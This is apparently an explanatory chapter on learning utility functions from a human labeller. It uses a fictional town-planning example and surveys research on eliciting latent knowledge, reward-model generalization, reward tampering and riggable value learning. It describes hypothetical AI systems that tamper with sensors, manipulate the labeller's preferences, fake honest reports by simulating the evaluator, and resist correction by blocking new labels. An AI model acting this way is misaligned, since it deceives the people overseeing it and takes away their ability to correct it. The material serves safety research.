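Judging from outside still leaves an alternative to V that is harder to rule out. In deployment, the planning system will score detailed simulations of towns, and for each one it could work out what a one-page description would contain. Let M(x) be the mark Ana would give after reading that page. Her labels are the marks she gives after reading such pages, so M matches all of them apart from chance errors. But for a pleasant town with lead in its water pipes that the page doesn't mention, M might be 8 and V might be 2.

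Abram Demski describes a similar problem in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, an essay on teaching a system goals about its environment. Suppose designers teach a system to build bridges by showing it examples. If it judges success by what its camera shows, it can succeed by playing a video of bridge-building in front of the camera. The designers can add examples of this trick labelled as failures, but they can't think of every trick in advance. A better design applies the learned goal to the system's model of the physical world, where a bridge and a video of a bridge are clearly different.

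Even then, Demski argues, one wrong hypothesis always fits at least as well as the right one. Under this hypothesis, "building a bridge" means the physical situations that people recorded and labelled as bridge-building for this system. Negative examples cannot rule it out, because a counterexample would have to be a situation that people labelled both as bridge-building and as not bridge-building. Demski tentatively suggests having people classify made-up examples, including worlds in which nobody is judging bridges. For this to work, the system would have to explain its model of those worlds in terms people understand, which Demski considers a large problem in itself.

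One commenter on the essay was frustrated that pointing at things in the world and asking for more of the same isn't guaranteed to work. Someone replied that they also felt it ought to work, but that the way people give feedback has to change. Another reader asked whether this was just overfitting, like a system that learns the piano in a green room and concludes that playing requires one. The comparison seems fair up to a point, but practising in rooms of other colours would correct that mistake, and there is no similar way to get labels on a bridge without somebody labelling it.

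Ana's training set already resembles Demski's remedy, since the towns she reads about are imaginary and she does her labelling outside them. That helps against hypotheses about labelling inside the described world, but not against M, which concerns what the real Ana would say about an imaginary town.

M and V differ because people care about things they never observe. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay by John Wentworth, describes an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country the pictures barely cover, and the person does not rank that world lower for it. In a few others, news photographs show mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI may conclude that the person wants mass killings kept out of the news.

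More pictures would reduce this error, but Wentworth thinks there is a deeper difficulty. What people value depends on latent variables, which are things they infer rather than see directly, such as whether a stranger's smile is sincere. These variables belong to the person's own model of the world and may match nothing in the AI's model, or nothing in the world. Someone can sincerely care about the happiness of ghosts, for example. "Tree" is easier because it picks out a pattern that any good model of the Earth would contain. For Ana, "neighbourly" might be a doubtful case. In the towns she read about, neighbourly places had front gardens, local shops and people who stay for decades. In a town with only some of these features, the planning system needs to know which of them she meant, if any.

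Wentworth also considers having the AI describe its possible actions and having people rank them. This fails if people can't foresee the consequences or lack the concepts to understand the action, as a premodern thinker would with genetic engineering. Lang and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their results on partly hidden states by assuming that the designers know what the labeller believes and how those beliefs relate to what happened.

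### Training a system to report what it knows

Christiano and colleagues study the gap between V and M by asking whether a system could report what people cannot see. In their example, an AI operates a vault that protects a diamond. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a sequence of actions, and a person judges from the forecast whether the diamond is safe. Some plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, but the forecast still looks fine. The predictor must somehow represent the tampering to forecast the picture correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

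The training questions come from easy cases in which people know the answer. A reporter could learn to convert the predictor's information into human terms (direct translation), or to predict what a person who watched the video would say (a human simulator). Both reporters answer every easy question correctly, so their training loss is identical. They differ on plans too sophisticated for the viewer to understand, where the translator reports the theft and the simulator reports that all is well.

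Christiano and colleagues look for training data that would favour the translator. Their method is a game in which one side proposes a strategy and the other looks for a case that defeats it.

| Source of better labels | How it could still fail |
|---|---|
| A trusted person runs the vault, tries to fool other viewers and labels the result | A reporter could simulate the most careful human viewer, who checks for every trick a person could invent |
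| AI assistants teach people more about the world before they label | Training a predictor may uncover facts more cheaply than science does, so it could still know things that people don't |
| People adopt whichever model of the world best predicts the videos | That model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", so they could not use it to label |

Preferring the simpler reporter may not help either. One example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules, in which people see only the number of live cells in large blocks. A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each familiar object, while a simulator needs only the rough rules people use to track objects. As the objects get larger, the translator can become more complicated than the simulator.

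Systematic labelling errors favour the simulator, because it reproduces them and the translator doesn't. Any change in Ana's condition that the designers failed to correct has the same effect, because a model that predicts her November gloom will fit her marks better than V does. Christiano and colleagues suggest that if training takes a billion labels, designers might need an error rate near one in a billion. Their proposed remedies include penalising an answer only when a person is confident that an alternative is better, training an AI to point out where the person might be wrong, and rechecking the few labels that most influence the result. In 2021 they regarded the problem as open but far from hopeless.

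In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove part of this argument formally. They call a system robustly capable if it earns the best possible reward under every distribution of situations considered. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the pattern of mistakes is learnable, every robustly capable system ends up simulating the evaluator, because honest answers lose reward wherever the evaluator is wrong. Flawless labels remove that pressure, but if the evaluator would make mistakes outside training, a training method that doesn't favour some robustly capable systems over others may still produce the simulator.

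One of Friedl and colleagues' lemmas also covers V and L. If two goals call for the same behaviour throughout training, an indifferent method may produce a system that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. These results show that failure is possible, but not how likely it is. They also assume that people and the system divide the world into the same variables, so they do not address Wentworth's problem. The impossibility theorem does not cover methods that examine a system's internal workings or are biased towards honest systems, but Friedl and colleagues do not offer such a method.

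### New kinds of town and new moods

A correction for the labeller can also fail for a more ordinary reason: distribution shift, where new cases differ from the training data. Both the states and the labeller can shift in this way.

Ana marked the three anchor towns, all of them ordinary, 20, 50 and 80 in March and 10, 35 and 60 in November. To convert a November mark to the March scale, the council multiplies it by 1.2 and adds 8, so 60 becomes 80. If she marked harshly in November because ordinary towns had begun to bore her, she may not have been harsh with a car-free town built on a lake. Her 60 for that town would then already be on the March scale, and the conversion would overrate it by 20 points. The council would make the same error if it applied the November formula to marks she gave the following June, after returning to her March habits.

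A model that infers a hidden variable for her condition has a similar weakness, because in June the variable may need a value unlike any in training. The labeller may not notice her new condition either. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who move to a slightly different atmosphere and slowly lose their judgement, without symptoms obvious enough for anyone to notice. Preferences can also change while the model stays the same, as happened with the least stable participants in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues.

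One might hope to adapt to a new condition from a few fresh answers, without retraining. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* proves that a model which does this from choices alone cannot adapt to every set of preferences missing from its training. Recording how long people take to choose removes the obstacle, under a standard model of decision-making. In that model, evidence builds up at a rate equal to the difference in utility, with random fluctuations, until it reaches ½ for one option or −½ for the other. If p is the probability of choosing the first option, the average end point is p − ½, so

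difference in utility = (p − ½) / average time taken

The proposal averages over several annotators who share the same preferences. Ana would have to answer the same questions repeatedly, and she may answer slowly because she is tired, which has nothing to do with utility.

Optimisation makes any shift worse, because the planning system searches for the towns with the highest scores and tends to find those that the model overrates. Suppose a thousand towns are equally good, and the model's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. The town with the highest score will be overrated by about 16 points on average, even though the errors across all the towns average out to about zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the mismatch between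 a reward model's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on what the optimised system produces. In chatbots, this gap can show up as long-winded or confidently false answers that the reward model scores highly.

### Learned rewards that failed to train a new agent

Experiments on simulated robots showed how easily such a gap can go unnoticed. In one common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the agent and the reward model train in turns, and the labeller compares clips of the agent's current behaviour. If the agent ends up behaving well, the reward model seems to have learned the task. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by freezing the reward model and using it to train a new agent from scratch.

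One of their tasks was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that earns reward for speed. The experimenters trained every reward model on 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, but varied the original agent's total practice from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each amount of practice, they trained ten reward models and used each one to train five new agents. More practice made the original agents better and the new agents worse. They suggest this is probably because a well-practised agent supplies mostly clips of good running, so the reward model learns little about the clumsy movements of a beginner. The effect did not appear in a simple grid world.

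They showed another failure on a 20-by-20 grid divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap. Agents earned reward for staying in the inside room. The original agents rarely left it, so the reward model had few labels for the outside room and sometimes scored cells there higher than any cell inside. Some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the experimenters averaged five reward models trained on different samples of the data, every new agent did at least as well as its original. The average varied less in unfamiliar cells, so a mistakenly high score from one model was less likely to mislead an agent.

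All the labels came from a program with fixed preferences, so these failures occurred without any change in the labeller. McKinney and colleagues caution that the tasks were simple and that what helped in them may not help at a larger scale. The HalfCheetah result is a reason for the council not to let an early version of the planner choose what Ana reads. If it showed her only attractive towns, her marks would provide little information about the mediocre ones that a new planner has to search through.

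### Labelling imagined states first

ReQueST, an earlier method, addressed the shortage of labels for unusual states. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues introduced it in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), aiming to label dangerous states without an agent having to visit them. They illustrate the idea with two possible train drivers, one who wants as few deaths as possible and one who refuses to steer a train into anyone. The two drivers make the same choice whenever some track is empty or staying on course kills fewer people. Labels can distinguish between them only in situations where staying on course would kill more people than switching, but switching would still kill someone.

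ReQueST first learns a model of how the environment behaves. It uses the model to invent sequences of states, asks the user to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral, retrains the reward model and repeats. It looks for four kinds of sequence: those on which several reward models disagree most, those with the highest predicted reward, those with the lowest, and those least like anything already labelled. High-reward sequences reveal states that the model wrongly considers good. Each search maximises

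usefulness of the labels + λ × log-probability of the sequence

where a larger λ keeps the sequences more realistic.

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. It started near the goal in training but near the trap in the final test. With methods that collected labels only for states the agent had visited, the agent did not learn about the trap and fell into it 75 per cent of the time. ReQueST identified all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered one. However, that agent reached the goal in only roughly 60 to 80 per cent of trials, according to a chart in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019).

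In another test, a classifier was trained on images of the handwritten digits 5 to 9 and tested on 0 to 4. ReQueST did far better than a method limited to the training images, but the component that generated its images had been trained on all ten digits. The best λ also varied between tasks. Unrealistic sequences were essential in the trap task, whereas performance in a car-racing game was best when every sequence was possible under the learned model.

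The users in these tests were programs that applied the true reward, so they never misread a strange image. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the approach with people. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring a three-dimensional arena so that the system could learn how it worked. They spent another 10 hours watching clips the system had generated and drawing a curve of how well each one was going. The task was to eat three apples without falling off the edge. The agent ate two on average, with between 3 and 20 times fewer unsafe events than standard reinforcement learning, counting the contractors' own falls. The standard agent ate all three but fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge.

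In a second arena, the standard agent's reward depended on the distance between two blocks, and it pushed them apart instead of eating apples. The ReQueST agent's rewards came from contractors who watched imagined clips from outside and marked contact with the blocks as bad, so the agent gained nothing by moving them. This arrangement separates V from L, and it worked because the contractors could see the blocks. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may find ways to tamper that people cannot recognise.

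### How recent reward models generalise

Most later evidence concerns reward models for chatbots, and it shows that accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is a poor guide to how useful a reward model will be in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, those with higher scores on the benchmark RewardBench tended to produce worse chatbots. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports results for eight reward models that it labels strong. Their benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, but the chatbots trained with them by reinforcement learning all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best chatbot, though by a margin small enough to be chance. The same paper reports that a reward model's usefulness also depends on how well it matches the chatbot being trained.

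Small changes in wording can also make reward models less accurate. *reWordBench* (2025) altered prompts and answers in ways meant to preserve the right ranking, then measured how often reward models still preferred the better answer. Accuracy fell substantially for both large and small models, in many cases to below chance. Some alterations changed the scores drastically but left the ranking intact. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which uses the same benchmark, counts 28 types of alteration, including turning the text into speech and back again. *reWordBench* also reports that training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores made it more robust to other kinds of alteration.

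Robots have a comparable problem with unfamiliar objects. *GIFT* (2026) notes that a reward learned from demonstrations with particular objects can give arbitrary or misleading values to states that contain new ones. It proposes tying the reward to the person's broader intention rather than to features that happened to occur together in training. This would help with Ana's front gardens and local shops if the system identified her intention correctly.

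### Checks before deployment

The council can begin by testing the utility function on marks that differ from the training set. A random sample of held-out marks resembles the training set, so the model will usually predict it well. A harder test is to leave every town with a tram out of training, or everything Ana marked in October and November, and see how well the model predicts those marks. New anchors should include unfamiliar kinds of town, and Ana should mark the anchors again after any large change in her life.

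It can then search for failures the way ReQueST does, by showing her the towns that the model scores highest and lowest before anyone builds them. Separately trained models will often give different scores to a town unlike any in training, which is a reason to ask her about it. Agreement between their scores is weaker evidence, because all the models might have learned L. To test for L, the designers can change only the future resident's opinions in a description and see whether the score changes with them. They can also reword descriptions without changing the facts, which should barely change the score.

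The results of optimisation need separate testing. McKinney and colleagues recommend training a new agent on the frozen reward, which for the council means running a different planner on the same utility function. Someone must then judge the resulting plans independently of the model. For language models, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) similarly recommends checking whether a trained system improves on independent tests and looking closely at outputs with unusually high scores but little independent support. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that designers should track how far training has moved the system from its starting behaviour, since the labels become less informative about its outputs the further it moves.

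The council cannot distinguish V from M by asking Ana her opinion of pages, however many she reads. To tell them apart, it could adapt the vault operator example from Christiano and colleagues. An engineer would design a town with a serious fault that does not show on the page, such as the lead pipes, and the planning system would score the full simulation. A high score would be strong evidence that the model has learned to predict what Ana would say about the page. A low score would show only that the model can detect the kinds of fault an engineer thinks of.

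## What changes when the system can influence the labeller

Once the council starts using the planning system, the system's actions can change Ana's preferences. It could run a tram past her bedroom window, or publicise car parks until she likes them. She may then label towns differently, and whether that raises the system's score depends on which of her labels are used to calculate it.

Suppose the system can build a park, which Ana marks 80 today, or a car park, which she marks 30. It can also run a publicity campaign that would lead her to mark the car park 95. If nobody had ever switched the system on, her marks would still have changed slightly by next year, to 75 for the park and 35 for the car park.

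| Labels that set the score | Park | Car park and campaign | What the system builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those Ana gave before the system acted | 80 | 30 | Park |
| Those she gives after it has acted | 80 | 95 | Car park |
| Those she would have given if it had stayed off | 75 | 35 | Park |

### How actions reach the score

With fixed labels, Ana's condition while labelling affects her labels, which affect the utility function and therefore the score. The system's actions also affect the score by changing the town. They may change Ana too, but that can't affect the utility function, because the designers finished it before the system did anything.

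If Ana keeps providing labels, the system's actions can also affect its score by changing her condition, which changes her new labels and the utility function learned from them. The system can then raise its score either by improving the town or by changing Ana.

Counterfactual labels are the ones Ana would give if the system stayed off. The score applies the utility function learned from those labels to the town as it really is after the system acts. The system's real actions cannot affect the counterfactual labels.

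Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse such arrangements with causal influence diagrams, which show cause and effect as arrows. Here, a system has a "motive" to change something if the change would raise its score. This is possible only if a path of arrows runs from the system's actions through that thing to its score. Such a path does not prove that the motive exists, since the effect along it may be zero.

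The essay *Value learners & wireheading* offers a quicker test, which is to ask whether pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains would raise the system's expected score. In the example above, pressing it would raise the score only in the middle row.

### Judging the future by labels already given

Hibbard (2012), in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, worked out a version of the fixed arrangement for a very powerful system. A first-stage program observes people and builds a model of the world that includes a model of each person. A second-stage system then acts, and scores possible futures by having the modelled people rate them from 0 to 1. If the raters were the people as they would be in each future, the system could raise its score by changing them. Hibbard therefore replaces

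rating of the future by the person living in it

with

rating of the future by the person as they were when the system started

The model of the present person explores a simulation of the future and then rates it. Hibbard also counts only the people who exist at the start, so that the system gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please. Hibbard acknowledges a weakness in this approach, which is that the modelled person only looks at the future and does not live in it.

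Holding the labels fixed removes the system's direct incentive to change Ana only if the model has learned the right rule from them. If it has instead learned L, the mark a town's resident would give, the system still gains by drugging her, even though the rule is frozen.

Even with the right rule, the system may change Ana as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. An assistant that scores everything by his initial preferences will push him into poetry, and he will hate it once he is a poet. The change in Derek's preferences doesn't affect the assistant's score. Similarly, if a system builds trams because of Ana's March marks, its score stays the same even if living beside one puts her off them. Scoring by initial preferences can also entrench them, which matters when choosing which preferences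 should count.

An agent with a fixed utility function also needs accurate information about the town. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, and illustrate it with an agent that moves on a grid and earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to its view. One remedy is a reward function that depends on the agent's whole history and gives no reward once the agent has tampered with its view. Such a function exists whenever some fixed course of action reliably completes the task, but the simplest one rewards only that exact course, and it would be easier to program the agent to follow that course directly.

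Another remedy, also from Hibbard, is to base the reward on the system's own beliefs about the world, so that it gets no reward for a diamond it believes is fake. The reward function must then be able to interpret those beliefs. If further training changed how the system stores them, so that (0.9, 0.1) came to mean what (0.1, 0.9) used to mean, the same reward function would encourage the opposite behaviour.

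### Why a system may resist new labels

The council will probably want to correct mistakes in the learned function. Suppose the function wrongly gives car parks a value of 90, and the council plans to collect new labels in June that will lower this to 30. The system's current function rates a future with the correction as worse than one without it, because the system will build fewer car parks after the correction. If the system predicts this, it has an incentive to prevent the June labelling.

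Hibbard's earlier paper, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), presents the same reasoning as a safety feature. It proves that an agent will not choose to change its utility function if it judges the change by its current utility function and requires a strict gain before changing anything. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) drops the strict-gain requirement and compares three agent designs. In its example, an agent plays chess through a text interface with a bug that lets the agent replace its own utility function.

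An agent that scores each future moment with whatever utility function it will have by then does best by installing one that gives everything the maximum score. If the agent uses its current function but doesn't realise that a new function would change its later actions, it is indifferent to the replacement and might make it by accident. If it uses its current function and foresees the effect, it leaves the function alone, because a later self that gave every result the maximum score would do worse by the current function. But this last agent will also resist its designers' corrections, and if it learns values by updating its utility function, it will try to stop learning.

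Everitt, Hutter and colleagues look for a way to remove an agent's incentive to alter its reward function without making it resist changes to that function. They write the reward in state S as R(S; Θ), where Θ stands for the function's settings. An ordinary agent at time k maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over future times t, so it can profit from altering later settings. Under current-function optimisation, the agent instead maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k), which uses today's settings throughout. It can then either take into account that new settings will change its later actions, or plan as if it will always follow today's settings, even though it won't.

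They illustrate the difference on a grid of rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the initial settings reward rocks by mistake. Visiting the user corrects the settings, and two other squares let the agent change them itself. For an agent that plans perfectly, they derive the following:

| Design | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Changes the settings so that both rocks and diamonds pay, then collects both |
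| Today's settings, foreseeing updates | Avoids the user and the settings, and collects rocks |
| Today's settings, ignoring future updates | Neither avoids the user nor touches the settings, and ends up collecting diamonds |

Ignoring updates gives the intended result here, but it also leaves the agent with no reason to protect its settings from accidents. The better design therefore depends on whether accidents or uncorrected mistakes are the bigger danger. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) traces the idea of optimising the current objective back to 2003 and reports that its deep-learning method reached optimal returns in its tests.

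These results depend on three assumptions, which can each fail for the council:

- The utility function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the system's actions. If a neighbouring council's planner could read it, the system might change it to convince that planner that it will cooperate.
- The utility function is uninformative about how the world will develop. Suppose Ana corrects the system whenever it undervalues flood defences, and her corrections reveal which streets flood. The system could then gain by provoking a correction.
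- The utility function is state-based, so it scores the town and not the utility function that the system will have later. If Ana gave higher marks to towns whose planner shares her tastes, the system could raise its score by altering itself.

If an agent foresees updates, the result that its only motive concerning its utility function is to preserve it depends on all three. The second is unnecessary for an agent that ignores future updates, because it plans as if none will happen. Everitt and colleagues model agents that learn while they act. They expect many of the results to carry over in some form to training on data collected beforehand, such as Ana's 2,000 labels, but they left the details to later work.

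Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, removes the resistance by compensating the agent for the change. When its utility function switches from u to v, its new utility becomes

v − (expected v if the switch happens) + (expected u if it doesn't)

If the system expects 80 from u and only 30 from v, it receives a constant 50 at the switch and therefore expects 80 whether or not the switch happens. The constant doesn't affect its later choices, so the system pursues v from then on. But before the switch, it will give up any amount of v for the slightest gain in u. Because it is indifferent to the switch, it also has no reason to preserve the mechanism that delivers the update, and it might build helpers that lack such a mechanism.

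### When labels keep arriving

Indifference gives a system no reason to seek out labels. To have one, the system must judge its actions by what it will have learned. *Value learners & wireheading* describes a drone delivering a sandwich to someone who may be at home or at work. The drone can find out where they are, for a small penalty. If it treats "go home" and "go to work" as two equally weighted goals and judges by those weights, finding out seems worthless, because either destination earns half the credit. Finding out seems worthwhile only if the drone judges each outcome by the goal it will have after learning the location.

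Armstrong's "Cake or Death" example illustrates this with numbers. An agent gives equal weight to two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which function is correct. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, the two answers are equally likely, and it bakes the cake or causes the deaths depending on the answer. The expected utility of asking is 0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1 under the agent's present mixed values, so it doesn't ask. But if the agent scores each outcome by the values it will have after the answer, the expected utility of asking rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks.

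But judging by future values creates a new problem when the agent can predict the answer. If it predicts "cake", asking now leads to one cake and a utility of 1, while not asking still gives 1.5, so it deliberately avoids asking. If it could make three cakes but cause only one death, it would instead seek the answer. Armstrong proposes a rule called conservation of expected ethics, under which no action may change the expected probability that a given utility function is correct. Similarly, with ordinary evidence, someone who knows that they will be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today.

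The rule has to hold given any fact, not only on average. Suppose the agent thinks cake and death are equally likely to be the right value. It can make either three of one or one of the other, and will learn which is easier to make before it acts. If it doesn't ask about values, it can make three of the easier one, for an expected utility of 1.5. If it knows that a reliable source would say the harder one is right, it expects a utility of only 1 from asking. The agent therefore avoids asking, even though the answer favours neither cake nor death on average.

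### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turned these problems into general definitions. A history h is everything the agent has done and observed by the end. A learning process gives each candidate reward function R a probability P(R | h). The agent tries to maximise

Σ P(h | π) × Σ P(R | h) × R(h)

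where π is its policy, the first sum runs over histories and the second over reward functions. The policy affects both which histories occur and which reward function will judge them.

A process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines the correct reward function, and the history serves only as evidence about the environment μ:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

A process is unriggable if the reward function that the agent expects to end up with, averaged over everything that might happen, is the same for every policy:

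Σ P(h | π) × (average R given h) does not depend on π

This has to hold from every point in the history onwards. If some policy changes the average, the process is riggable. Both definitions depend on the agent's prior beliefs about its environment, so the same learning rule can be safe under one set of beliefs and riggable under another.

The main example is a child choosing between two careers. The child asks one parent and adopts the answer as the correct reward function. Banking is the easier career, so the banker's reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor's gives 1. The table shows three sets of prior beliefs about what the parents would say.

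| What the child believes | Average result of asking the mother | Average result of asking the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both would say banker or both doctor, with equal chances | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
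| The mother would certainly say banker and the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

If the parents agree on a career for the child, their answer is settled before the child asks either of them. But if the child knows that they disagree, the child effectively chooses the career by deciding which parent to ask.

The process in the middle row is influenceable. In one possible world, the mother would say banker and the father doctor. If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", this world and the one in which both parents would say banker are equally likely, and the child is certain that banker is correct. So banker must be correct in both worlds. If the child instead asks the father and hears "doctor", the same reasoning makes doctor correct in the first world. The environment alone therefore can't determine the correct career in that world, so it must depend on whom the child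 asks.

An unriggable process can still lead to very bad behaviour. For example, a coin toss decides whether a chess-playing agent plays white or black, and its reward function rewards a win by that colour. Before the toss, the agent can swap the reward functions but not the colours, which would reward it when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

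Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse: if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward function after every history. For the middle row of the table, the counterpart uses odd combinations of reward functions. If both parents would say banker, the correct function is one and a half times the banker's minus half the doctor's. The two processes lead to the same optimal behaviour, so the chess agent's trick remains, redescribed as ordinary learning about stranger reward functions.

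### Rigging and certain loss

Rigging can lead an agent to accept a sure loss. Suppose that the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, under either reward function, and knows that the parents disagree. Asking the mother gives 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father gives 1, so the child asks the mother, which makes the banker's function the one that applies. But this choice scores a point lower under both functions. Asking the father would have given 10 instead of 9 under the banker's function, and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor's.

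Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never chooses a course of action whose every possible outcome is worse, under every reward function in play, than every possible outcome of some alternative. The best policy for a riggable process may also avoid such a course with its present reward functions, but there is always a way to relabel them so that the best policy chooses one. Relabelling replaces each function with another while keeping mixtures intact, so a half-and-half mixture of two old functions becomes a half-and-half mixture of their replacements.

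They also trained agents on a version of the career example, set on a four-by-three grid. Money lies just north of the starting square and a stethoscope just south. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The money is worth 10 under the banker's reward function, and the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor's. Until the agent asks a parent, its reward function is the average of the two.

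A standard agent adopted the answer of whichever parent it asked first. A counterfactual agent used the answer the mother would have given if the agent had walked straight to her, which the experimenters treated as correct. Each result comes from 1,000 training runs.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
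| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both banker or both doctor, equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, the standard agent could already predict the mother's answer, but its reward function changes only when it hears that answer, so it makes an unnecessary trip to ask her. In the second row, it can predict that either parent would say doctor. Asking would leave it with the function that gives a reward of only 1, so it keeps its equal mix of the two reward functions, takes the money and calculates its reward as 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the correct function, it gets no reward for the money and loses 0.1 for the move. In the third row, it asks the father because he is nearer, and goes wrong whenever the parents disagree.

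The third comparison depends on the experimenters counting the mother's answer as correct. If they had counted the father's, the standard agent would have done better. The pointless trip is stronger evidence of a fault, because going straight to the money is better under both reward functions. The council could see all three behaviours in a planner that updates only on official surveys. The planner might commission a survey whose result it can already predict, put off one that would make its job harder, or survey whichever residents are easiest to reach.

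Carroll and colleagues later examined whether a shorter planning horizon would help. In their simple case, the world is predictable, the person has two possible sets of preferences, and a change from one to the other is permanent. They score each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment. If the best long-run average score after the change is higher than the best without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy causes the change. In a related example, exposing someone to conspiracy theories scores −100 by their original preferences at the first step and +100 at each later step, so exposing them gives the higher total score over a horizon of three or more steps.

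A short horizon can remove that motive, but it can create others. Clickbait raises a user's engagement immediately and reduces trust later, so only a system with a longer horizon would count the lost trust against it. *MONA* (2025) combines short-sighted optimisation with an overseer's approval of each action, so the foresight comes from the overseer. It proves that the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but the agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think that the current action will turn out well.

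### Labels that would have arrived

Armstrong and colleagues describe a general way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose we tell an agent to maximise the reward function written in an envelope. If someone wrote it an hour ago, the agent can't influence it. If someone will write it in an hour, the agent can write its own instead. If the instruction refers to what someone would have written in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on, the agent again can't influence it. It can still put its own message in the envelope, but that gives it no information about what would have been there.

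Formally, the designers choose a default policy and define

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | default policy, μ) × P(R | h)

For each possible environment, the agent works out which histories the default policy would have produced and which reward functions the original process would have learned from them. The result depends on the environment and the default policy, not on what the agent actually does. For Ana, the default might be leaving the planner switched off, and the agent would use the labels she would have given next year without it.

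Nobody can observe the labels Ana would have given without the system, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call the fundamental challenge of causal inference. The council therefore needs a causal model of how her preferences change. Suppose she marks the tram town 50 in November and 60 after ten months of publicity for trams. Those marks are consistent with the publicity adding 3 points a month, in which case she would have given it 30 without the system, or 1 point a month, in which case she would have given it 50.

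The council could estimate the effect by running the publicity in randomly chosen months or on randomly chosen streets. Everitt and colleagues point out that this kind of learning works only if the causes are stable, meaning that they operate the same way in the real world and the imagined one. That condition could easily fail here, because publicity might sway Ana mainly by having already swayed her neighbours. Its effect on one street would then be a poor guide to its effect on the whole town.

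Someone also has to choose the default policy. In the grid experiment, a default of walking to the mother made the mother's answer correct by definition. Kanwal and Tran note that the right comparison for an educational system might be a human tutor rather than no teaching. They use the baseline differently, to limit influence without forbidding it. Their rule caps how far a person's preferences may move from the baseline, both at each step and in total.

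Counterfactual labels can also leave out things Ana has good reason to tell the system. Suppose the council builds the tram and she finds that it keeps her awake. Without the system there would have been no tram and she would never have learned this, so her complaint is missing from the labels that count. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real update if nobody would have made it under the default policy.

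Carroll and colleagues raise a similar objection to scoring by the preferences people would have had without the system. Scoring this way means giving up on helping people improve their preferences beyond what would have happened anyway. It can still lead to unwanted influence, as with Derek, whose ambition would have persisted without the assistant. Carroll and colleagues also consider a stricter rule that requires people's preferences to develop exactly as they would have without the system, but in most of their examples the only optimal policy under this rule was to do nothing.

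### Treating the intended utilities as a hidden fact

Everitt and colleagues describe another uninfluenceable design, which they call direct learning. The system treats the intended utility function U as a fact about the world that it can't change, and treats labels as evidence:

P(U | labels) is proportional to P(labels | U, what the system did) × P(U)

If Ana gives the car park a high mark after a campaign, the system should estimate how likely she was to do so without the campaign. In the rocks-and-diamonds example, an agent that does this visits a trustworthy user as soon as it can, and then collects diamonds. It would not update on data from another source that it knew was untrustworthy.

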